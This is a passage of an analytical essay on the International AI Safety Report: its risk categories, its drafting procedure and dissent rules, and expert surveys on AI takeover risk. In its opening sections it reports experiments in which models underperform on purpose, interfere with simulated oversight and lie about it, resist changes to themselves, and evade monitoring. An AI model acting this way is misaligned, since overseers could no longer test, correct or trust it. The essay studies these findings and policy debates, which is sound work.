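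The 2026 entry relies much more on experiments and no longer discusses the mathematical models. In at least some experiments, leading AI models had begun to recognise reliably that they were being tested. In others, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. When researchers instructed models to pursue a goal at all costs, some interfered with simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A sceptic may object that such an instruction largely produces the result, and a concerned expert may answer that people will give real systems careless instructions too.

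These findings changed what the report says about existing systems. According to the 2024 edition, they posed no significant risk because their capabilities were limited. According to the 2026 edition, they show "early signs of relevant capabilities". Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, still judge that the systems they examined could not cause a loss of control. They add that models which show such behaviour in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or are detected. To cause a loss of control, a system would need to use several of these capabilities together, over long periods and outside the laboratory.

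Bengio was more emphatic when he spoke for himself. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could not be "in total denial" about them. His remarks somewhat overstate how new the evidence was, at least for deception, since his interim edition had already described examples. They also go further than the 2026 entry, in which he and his colleagues say there is not enough evidence to determine whether and how present behaviour would develop into a loss of control.

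The joint text is compatible with both interpretations partly because of its vocabulary. In 2026, "oversight evasion" replaced "scheming" in the list of capabilities. Bengio and colleagues define the new term by what a system observably does, and state that their definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. They describe one model's behaviour during training as "consistent with" an attempt to prevent changes to itself. Experts can accept this description whether they believe the model was pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns from its training data. These experts can still disagree about whether the behaviour is a warning of something worse. When Bengio and colleagues discuss an early chatbot that threatened a user, they say it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

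### A fault or a strategy

The 2026 edition puts loss of control under the same heading as reliability failures, such as chatbots that invented legal precedents, a chatbot that described a non-existent discount for bereaved passengers, and systems that made arithmetic errors. To a sceptic, this grouping makes loss of control look like an engineering problem that can be solved with better testing and sensible limits on what AI systems may do. Experts who are concerned about loss of control can still point to its formal listing as a risk, with its own discussion of evidence, remedies and challenges for policymakers.

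The chapter on malfunctions also gives loss of control a good deal of space, as an expert concerned about it would want. Going by the page numbers in the tables of contents, loss of control took up about 3 of the chapter's 7 pages in 2024, 10 of 22 in 2025 and 8 of 13 in 2026. This emphasis is clear from the chapter but not from its heading, which covers loss of control together with reliability failures.

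Bengio and colleagues distinguish reliability failures from loss of control. Present systems sometimes have reliability failures, in which they do a task badly and produce output that conflicts with what developers or users intended, as when a chatbot invents a legal precedent. Loss of control would require much greater capabilities, which the system would also have to use in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. Such a system could be very good at pursuing the wrong task.

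An experiment that appears in both the 2025 and 2026 editions falls between these two cases. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned to reach a place instead of collecting a coin. "Malfunction" is a fair word for this, since nobody would suspect the agent of hiding anything. The word fits less well if a far more capable system has learned the wrong goal and behaves as its developers want only while they are watching.

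Engineers can normally estimate how often a product fails by trying it many times under realistic conditions. But if an AI system recognises the trials and behaves differently in them, a thousand successful trials may reveal little about how it behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. Repairs would also be harder to trust. The same researchers report that early attempts to reduce oversight-evading behaviour have not eliminated it, and that penalising it can produce outputs that escape monitoring without meeting the intended goal.

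The heading may also mislead people about the effect of technical progress. They might reasonably expect malfunctions to become rarer as a technology matures, and better models may well invent fewer legal precedents. But loss of control becomes possible only if AI systems become much more capable. Greater capability does not make it inevitable, and Bengio observed in the interim edition that some of the more capable recent systems had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training and oversight. Still, a government that saw both problems as signs of an immature technology could wrongly conclude that it only had to wait for the technology to improve.

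If the behaviour is strategic, developers need safeguards that work even when they cannot trust the model, much as a bank limits what any one employee can do. The 2026 entry treats where people deploy a system as one of three conditions for loss of control, alongside the system's capabilities and its tendency to misuse them. This condition covers how critical the surrounding infrastructure is and what the system can access and has permission to do. Sceptics may find such safeguards easier to accept than the theory behind them, because an expert who sees only faulty software also has good reason to limit its permissions.

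Some routes to a loss of control are not malfunctions. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio distinguishes "active" scenarios, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, from "passive" ones, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them because they trust the systems too much or because competitors are doing the same. A passive loss of control resembles a systemic risk, and Bengio and colleagues partly cover similar scenarios in their 2026 entry on human autonomy. Someone might also deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine control. That could be malicious use, although the person might sincerely believe that humanity should give way to superior AI. The 2026 edition keeps this deliberate case under malfunctions.

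Bengio's placement was reasonable because researchers had paid most attention to active scenarios that nobody intends, which fit the heading best. The entry fits the heading better now than it did in 2024, when Bengio counted pressure to delegate decisions to AI among the causes of a loss of control and did not treat passive scenarios separately. Sceptics and concerned experts therefore share a category partly because the later editions concentrate on the scenarios that belong there. The placement stayed the same across three editions, even as the evidence changed. This may be because both groups found it acceptable, or because nobody thought it worth reopening.

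### The entries that disappeared in 2026

The number of entries fell from thirteen to eight. Malicious use still has four. Systemic risks went from six to two, losing the entries on privacy, copyright and environmental damage, among others. Malfunctions went from three to two because bias, which came between product failures and loss of control, no longer has an entry.

Bengio and colleagues explain that they wanted to focus on emerging risks because policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is weakest. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues also did not want to duplicate the work of the UN panel, which does cover human rights and the environment in its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*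 (2026).

Thin evidence cannot fully explain which entries were dropped. In the interim edition, Bengio described bias as well evidenced but unsolved. Strong evidence alone doesn't explain leaving bias to others either, because harms from AI-generated media kept their entry, and he and his colleagues say the evidence on those harms is now robust too. The focus on the frontier of AI capabilities explains more. Bias was a problem in AI long before general-purpose systems attracted attention, whereas more capable systems directly help fraudsters produce convincing fakes.

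The 2026 edition still mentions subjects that no longer have their own entries. Its examples of reliability failures include biased medical information and an AI agent that exposed a user's private image to an outside tool. In his foreword, India's technology minister still names concentration of power among the challenges that the report reviews, although the entry on market concentration is gone.

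This suggests an objection to the idea that the categories brought experts together. Besides the sceptics and the experts concerned about takeover, a third group cares most about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or medical care. The other two groups may have found it easier to agree once the report had set aside this group's main concern. Someone who studies discrimination might well object to a chapter on malfunctions that has eight pages on a hypothetical event and no entry on a documented harm.

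The order of events counts against this explanation. The three headings, the placement of loss of control and the sentence with three expert opinions all date from May 2024, when the report still had entries on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Sceptics and concerned experts could therefore share a report before it was narrowed. The narrowing may even have made the arrangement less comfortable for sceptics, because it removed bias, which many of them could easily accept as a risk, and left reliability as the only such risk under malfunctions.

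The objection is stronger when it concerns whose agreement the report represents. Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that their scope is narrower than in 2025, but a minister who sees eight risks under the broad title *International AI Safety Report* could easily assume that over 100 experts consider these the ones that matter. Bengio and colleagues could have kept the three categories without narrowing the scope, since the same headings had held all thirteen entries in two earlier editions.

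## Drafting records: who contributed and how disagreements were settled

Many experts contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, but only its chair, Yoshua Bengio, can make the final decisions on its scope, writers and content, including the wording. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures published about three months before the interim edition, gives him this authority.

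| Group | Who chooses the members | Role | Formal right to have dissent noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing group | The chair, with the secretariat's advice | Drafts the text | No |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Give the writers direction, advice and support | No |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations | Comments on drafts and meets at least twice per report | Yes |
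| Outside reviewers | The rules do not cover them | Comment on drafts | No |

A secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, run the secretariat.

When panel members disagree about a draft, the chair and secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

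Only panel members could formally register dissent, and the rules required Bengio to seek consensus only among them. Narayanan, Hinton and Russell are senior advisers and Kapoor is a writer, so neither rule covered them. The official record would therefore not show any disagreement between Narayanan and Russell over the text on loss of control.

Another rule affected the text more directly. It requires reports to state where experts agree, and "where and why" they disagree. This is enough to explain why Bengio listed three opinions about loss of control in the interim edition, which he would have had to do under any heading. He also gave general reasons why experts disagree about such risks, including different expectations about AI progress, but did not link them to the three opinions. The 2026 entry follows the rule more closely because it includes the sceptics' main reasons.

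The UK government wrote these rules for the interim and January 2025 editions and planned to review them before any later report. No revised version is known. The government's web page on Bengio's panel and procedures, last updated in July 2025, still mentions the option of noting dissent. Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a combined draft. The writers and the chair used the comments "where appropriate".

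### The objections from Ireland's nominee

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only one of the panel's 32 members whose differing views were noted in the interim edition. Bengio printed Seoighe's two points near the end.

Seoighe's first concern was that the general tone was too negative. He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought the language could suggest a bleak outlook for humanity whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

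Second, he asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from a social as well as a technical perspective, and cover the regulatory approaches that could reduce these risks. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it. He considered their omission significant.

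Neither point concerns AGI, the likelihood of a loss of control or the three headings. Many sceptics would share Seoighe's complaint about tone, but he did not dispute any particular risk. His request about rights is closer to the concerns of experts who work on existing harms, and the narrower 2026 edition moved further away from it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition, similarly criticises the report for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk, and argues that a reliable AI system is not necessarily safe.

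The pattern may reflect how easily a writer can accommodate each kind of objection. If a panel member considers loss of control implausible, the writer can add that some experts consider it implausible. A complaint about the tone of the whole report, or about a missing subject, is much harder to settle with one sentence. The disputes about takeover may therefore have been as serious as Seoighe's objections but been settled in the text, leaving no dissent to note at the end.

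Neither the January 2025 nor the February 2026 edition lists a section on differing views in its table of contents. Dissent could still appear in a footnote, which the rules also allow.

### Why silence is weak evidence of agreement

Panel members had several reasons to keep quiet about a disagreement. Governments had nominated them, so readers might have mistaken a personal objection for a national position. They also had little time, since Bengio's team produced the interim edition within about six months of the Bletchley summit. Some may have thought a disagreement about one entry did not justify a formal note, particularly in a text that disclaims their endorsement.

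Whether strong disagreement is recorded depends heavily on how readily members ask for a note, as some invented figures show. Suppose that five of the 32 members strongly disagreed with the passage on loss of control, and that each independently had a 10% chance of asking for a note. The chance that none of them asked would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each had a 50% chance of asking, it would be only about 3%. Seoighe's example shows that members could use the procedure, but not how readily the others would have done so.

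In the case of the United States, a disagreement, or at least a refusal, went unrecorded. Both the 2024 and January 2025 editions listed a US nominee from the Department of Commerce. In July 2025, Bengio's panel still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries. Three months later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counted 29 and no longer listed the United States.

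Bengio has confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. Its reasons are not public. It may have objected to the content or been withdrawing from international commitments generally, as it did from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Readers of the report could easily miss the loss of US backing, because the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" counts three organisations as well as 29 countries. American academics stayed on as writers and advisers.

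### What a name on the list shows

According to the disclaimer in the first two editions and in the October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, the text "does not represent" the views of its contributors or the governments that supported it. Since November 2025, the wording has been "does not necessarily represent". This is more believable, because Bengio had the final say over every sentence and presumably agreed with many of them. Readers still can't tell from either version which contributor accepts which claim.

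The rules give contributors "shared credit", so a name on the list shows only that someone helped and agreed to be named. That person may not have approved, or even read, the passage on loss of control. The interim edition lists Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as a senior adviser who contributed before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, so he may have left the project before the text was final.

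Still, an adviser's name on the report is some evidence of what that adviser thinks of it. Narayanan and Russell have been senior advisers for three full editions and two updates. If either had thought the report seriously misleading, staying on would have put his reputation at risk, because many readers never look at a disclaimer. It is reasonable to infer that both found the report tolerable, though not that they agreed with it.

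According to the report, the panel "provided technical feedback only". The organisers' launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), suggests more support by describing the report as "backed by" the panel.

### Who is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, dismisses their warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Neither he nor Yudkowsky is named as a contributor to or reviewer of any full edition, so the text did not have to satisfy either of them.

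LeCun may have been absent from the interim edition because of his employer rather than his opinions. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Bengio excluded representatives of private companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Governments could still nominate company employees to the panel, and Japan chose an executive from Sony. From January 2025 companies could review drafts, and Meta did so, though it is not known whether LeCun took part. The rule on companies does not explain the absence of Yudkowsky, who works at a non-profit.

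People close to the extreme most worried about AI takeover had some access to the drafts. The 2026 edition names about 70 informal reviewers, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Reviewers could comment but had no control over how the writers used their comments.

The writing group changed along with the scope. Deborah Raji, known for her audits of biased facial recognition systems, and Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, were in Bengio's writing group for the January 2025 edition but not the next one. The newcomers in 2026 included Tom Davidson, who models AI take-off, and Rose Hadshar, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought. The group may therefore have moved somewhat towards people who study the effects of very advanced AI, although Kapoor stayed and most members' views on takeover are not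 recorded. Loss of control remained listed under malfunctions. This is slightly encouraging by Rawls's test, since a mere truce might have changed as the balance shifted.

Charlotte Stix also joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Matthijs Maas was an informal reviewer. In 2021 the two had proposed incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy, and that theory best fits the idea of categories as a means of agreement. But neither was on the lists when Bengio's team set the headings in 2024, and there is no evidence that they applied the theory to the report later.

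### What contributors have said in public

No known account by Narayanan, Kapoor or the lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explains how the team chose its headings or settled disputed wording. The closest is Bengio's foreword to the interim edition, in which he thanks the panel for comments "initially shaping the report's scope", so government nominees influenced the outline before they saw a full draft. He does not say what they asked for or whether they discussed the categories.

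Contributors have said more about what they think matters in the finished text. Around the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio stressed new evidence that AI systems can deceive people, cheat and recognise when they are being tested. Francesca Rossi, who leads work on responsible AI at IBM, instead argued in an article by IBM (2026) that AI safety was "no longer mainly a model issue", but one of systems and deployment. She pointed to failures between components, and to human overseers who have too much to do or too little information to intervene effectively.

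Bengio's and Rossi's views are compatible, since a deceptive model may be more dangerous in a badly designed system. But Bengio emphasised what models do, while Rossi moved attention away from models, and both could cite the same report. Rossi is not among the named contributors, although IBM reviewed the text as a company. IBM sells AI governance software, which its article promotes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer her interpretation.

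The other experts in the article also chose subjects close to their own interests. Dawn Song, who works on computer security at Berkeley and advised on the first two editions, talked about AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the panel, was most surprised by the emotional effects of chatbots that habitually agree with users. He suggested that general-purpose chatbots might need legally required safeguards, a recommendation the report could not make. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher and informal reviewer, wanted more on the possible loss of human agency.

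Susan Leavy, a senior adviser from University College Dublin, told IBM that humanity was losing control of algorithms in a "much more mundane way" than through a hostile takeover, because people give up their autonomy voluntarily. The 2026 edition places loss of control under malfunctions and growing dependence on AI under systemic risks, so Leavy was describing a systemic risk in the language of a malfunction. If contributors regularly did this, the headings could hardly provide the common outline that Star and Griesemer's theory requires, but a single remark to a journalist is not enough to show that they do.

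Bengio's own remarks show that the disclaimer applies to him too. In his interview with Transformer, speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he argued that an international agreement on AI would be in countries' rational interest. He also worried that companies could use AI to create monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents, dangers he thought received too little attention. Yet the edition he was about to launch dropped the entry on market concentration.

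According to China Daily, Clare said that policymakers should make it a priority to understand the situation better, "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions". This supports the view that neutrality on policy was important to the report's appeal, but it isn't evidence about the categories.

### The comparison with the IPCC

The IPCC's practice also influenced the report's rules, according to the UK government's February 2024 press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. But governments have much less power over the AI report. The IPCC's member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Bengio's panel cannot block anything, so silence from its members is much weaker evidence of agreement than silence from an IPCC government.

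The IPCC also expresses uncertainty more exactly. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) explains that when IPCC authors cannot reach a consensus, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Bengio's terms for the probability of a loss of control, such as "implausible" and "likely", are not defined numerically.

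The search for consensus also has drawbacks. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that it had led the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities. One of their examples was sea-level projections that left out the possible rapid loss of polar ice, which scientists did not yet understand well. Loss of control is similar because it would be extreme and experts disagree about how it could happen. If every contributor could have vetoed the text, a sceptic might have removed the entry, or a concerned expert might have refused any sentence that called the risk implausible. Bengio could include both the entry and the doubts on his own authority, which may have protected the entry more than its place under malfunctions did.

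Proposals for a separate UN panel on AI describe other possible arrangements. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommend involving policymakers in such a panel, as the IPCC does. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall suggest that the panel's expert committee draft the annual report and include all credible positions. A council of 40 states could then change the wording by a two-thirds majority, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. The three consider the IPCC's reliance on consensus too slow for a yearly report on such a fast-moving technology. Under their plan, a state's silence would be more informative than that of a member of Bengio's panel, but politicians would gain some control over scientific language.

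### How much the procedure explains

Bengio's authority and the report's ground rules can explain how the report came together without reference to the three categories. His authority is enough to explain why it was finished, and he could have published the same material under four headings or ten even if his advisers had objected. Contributors were willing to be named in large part because the report carries a disclaimer and makes no recommendations, so they gave up less by taking part. The most important sentence about loss of control is there because of the rule on reporting disagreement.

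The categories might still have affected how comfortable people were with the result. Contributors can leave, and the procedure alone does not explain why Narayanan and Russell both stayed. Neither is known to have complained publicly about the headings, although both often criticise ideas about AI that they consider wrong. This suggests that the headings caused little disagreement, but it is not evidence that they resolved any, since both men might have accepted another arrangement just as readily.

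Bengio could have arranged the categories differently. Morse and colleagues, for example, propose a definition of risk that names loss of control separately from malfunction. If Bengio had done the same, his procedure would still have produced a report, but it is unclear whether the sceptics would have asked for changes or left.

The secretariat's files might show whether the categories helped experts agree. Its duties include collating the panel's comments, and the writers must have had earlier outlines. If the files showed that a sceptic objected to a separate chapter on loss of control and that the topic was then moved under malfunctions, that would be direct evidence that the categories helped. The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts with its authors' replies. No comparable archive is known for the *International AI Safety Report*, although its rules call for a process that is "open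 and publicly known".

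## Expert surveys: whether the categories follow the lines of disagreement

If the three categories separate agreed risks from disputed ones, experts should disagree about most of the risks in one category and largely agree about those in another. In a category that mixes the two, some risks should divide experts far more than others. The argument about the imaginary experts A and B works only if there is a mixed category, and malfunctions is the obvious candidate.

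To run the test properly, a researcher would ask the same experts to estimate the likelihood of all eight risks in the 2026 edition on one scale and to give their views on AI takeover. No such survey is known, but several come close enough to support a partial answer.

### Two groups that debated for eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them in April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, and formed two groups of 11. The sceptics had each put the chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record of predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who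 knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of its members.

The participants debated online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI.

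The participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two groups also largely agreed that capable AI would arrive. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. These sceptics therefore resemble Narayanan and Kapoor more than they resemble people who think AGI is impossible. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger.

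Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. In the best one they found, METR (an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group concludes that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning whether this had happened would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming slightly less worried if it had not happened.

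For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves: superforecasters for the sceptics, and five named alignment researchers for the concerned group. The *International AI Safety Report* may face the same difficulty, since a view attributed to "some experts" may influence only readers who already trust those experts.

### Misuse, malfunction and extinction

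The same 22 people also estimated the probability of various harms by 2100, and some of these correspond roughly to the report's categories.

| Outcome by 2100 | Closest category | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause human extinction | Malicious use | 0.03% | 0.5% | Concerned about 17 times higher |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | Malicious use | 4% | 2% | Sceptics 2 times higher |
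| AI intentionally causes human extinction | Malfunctions | 0.02% | 12% | Concerned 600 times higher |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | Malfunctions | 0.01% | 3% | Concerned 300 times higher |

The groups were much closer on misuse than on extinction caused by AI itself, and the sceptics were more worried than the others about misuse that leaves people alive but much worse off. This fits the overlap on malicious use in Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent writing. If malfunctions contained only extinction scenarios, the result would favour separating them from malicious use.

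But the gap also depends on how bad the outcome is. The two groups' medians were within a factor of ten of each other for a large fall in well-being caused directly by an AI system. The sceptics were therefore concerned about some of what an AI system might do on its own, but mainly doubted that it would kill everyone this century. Over the next thousand years, they put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, at 30%, compared with the concerned group's 40%. The malfunctions category thus includes some harms on which the groups were fairly close and others on which they differed by a factor of several hundred, which favours combination.

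Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about jobs or everyday reliability failures, such as invented legal precedents, so their figures cannot show whether the two groups agree about either. Because they recruited people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups does not show how common either view is among experts. Their figures also predate most of the laboratory findings in the 2026 edition.

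### A tool or an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

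Field found that the surveyed experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Experts in the other saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent. They expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they wanted AI researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

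Opinions differed widely on whether people could always switch such systems off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.3 and the academics 2.9. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These respondents could accept an entry on loss of control in a shared report and still think much of the alarm about it is unjustified.

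Many respondents did not know the arguments well. About 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bengio's example of the coffee-fetching machine, or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining them. This may help, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so unfamiliarity may not be why the others are sceptical. The sceptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their estimates.

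Field's survey clarifies what experts disagree about within the entry on loss of control. It can't show whether they disagree more about that entry than about others, because he didn't ask them about fraud, unreliable software or jobs.

### Ratings of 24 separate risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed for the test. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to society.

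Saeri and colleagues published averages with 95% confidence intervals, which measure uncertainty about the average rather than disagreement among experts. But they also give the number of experts for each risk, which allows a rough estimate of that disagreement. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 experts gave an average probability of 21.0%, with an interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. Such an interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so its width of 12.4 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 84 gives a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 29 percentage points.

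The table applies the same calculation to four other risks. The figures assume that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Closest place in the 2026 edition | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Estimated spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious use | 21.0% | 29 points |
| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | Malfunctions (reliability) | 12.8% | 20 points |
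| Misalignment | Malfunctions (loss of control) | About 17% | Among the most disputed, according to Saeri and colleagues |
| Dangerous capabilities | Malicious use and malfunctions | 21.5% | 27 points |
| Power centralisation | No entry; closest to systemic risks | 18.0% | 29 points |
| Competition between AI developers or states | No entry; closest to systemic risks | 16.6% | 20 points |

These spreads are all larger than the averages. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, many experts must have given low figures and a minority very high ones. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They explain that misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the risks that divided experts more because there is no historical record from which to estimate their probability. For other risks, such as cybercrime,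 experts can at least start from existing cases.

Within malfunctions, the panel disagreed more about misalignment than about some of the better-documented risks, and the estimated spread for false information is among the smallest in the table. This again favours combination. However, the two averages are only about four points apart, so the panel as a whole did not consider misalignment much more or less dangerous than false information. The low threshold for a catastrophe may partly explain this, because false information could conceivably cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

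Experts did not generally agree about malicious use either. The estimated spread for weapons and cyberattacks is as wide as that for power centralisation. This is consistent with Rosenberg and colleagues' result, because experts may disagree about cyberattacks for reasons unrelated to takeover. Two sceptics could disagree, for example, about whether defenders will keep up with attackers. Saeri and colleagues did not divide their panel into sceptics and concerned experts, so their figures can't show which risks divide those two groups.

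The experts also had different events in mind when they rated misalignment. One counted a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database as an AI pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one, and noted that a system with access to a biology laboratory could create a deadly virus by the same kind of mistake. Another expected economic and social damage from many specialised AI systems rather than a catastrophe from one superintelligence. Experts can evidently use the same label for a costly software fault and for human extinction, so they can more easily agree on the label than on how likely the risk is.

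The test cannot be completed for systemic risks. Saeri and colleagues' 24 risks included inequality and unemployment, overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, which correspond to the two systemic risks listed in 2026. But the main results for these risks are averages and rankings, which do not show how much individual experts disagreed. Overreliance came eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity, so its ranking depended heavily on who answered and how.

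Overall, the survey evidence supports combination for malfunctions, though not conclusively, and doesn't settle the question for systemic risks. The argument about A and B requires this result, but the result doesn't show that the heading helped anyone agree.

Some of the experts' main concerns have no entry in the 2026 edition. Asked for their top three concerns, 23.5% chose power centralisation, making it the second most common choice. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. By dropping the entry on market concentration, Bengio and colleagues may therefore have removed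 part of a subject on which experts disagree strongly.

### What a single probability leaves out

The best-known surveys of AI researchers are less useful for this test because their main question covers all three categories at once. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016, asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A respondent might be thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus, a system that escapes control, or a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute have the same limitation. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's summary of a *Bloomberg* article.

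AI Impacts' surveys give some idea of the numbers behind the three opinions on loss of control in Bengio's interim edition. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. In the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, adds that 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These proportions can't be applied directly to loss of control, but they suggest that neither serious concern nor scepticism is a fringe position among the researchers who replied.

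Surveys about when AGI will arrive are no better at dividing experts into the sceptical and the concerned. In the December 2024 round, researchers typically gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations could be automated, the date for an even chance was 2098. The same person could seem to expect AGI soon or to be sceptical, depending on which question they received.

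The latest figures come from an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Most saw the greatest risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. That would put malicious use and systemic risks ahead of malfunctions, but the poll was small and recorded only which risks respondents chose, not how much they disagreed about each.

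Forecasts of particular capabilities also vary greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the panel thought it 81% likely that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter thought it only 30% likely.

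### Who answers, and who wrote the report

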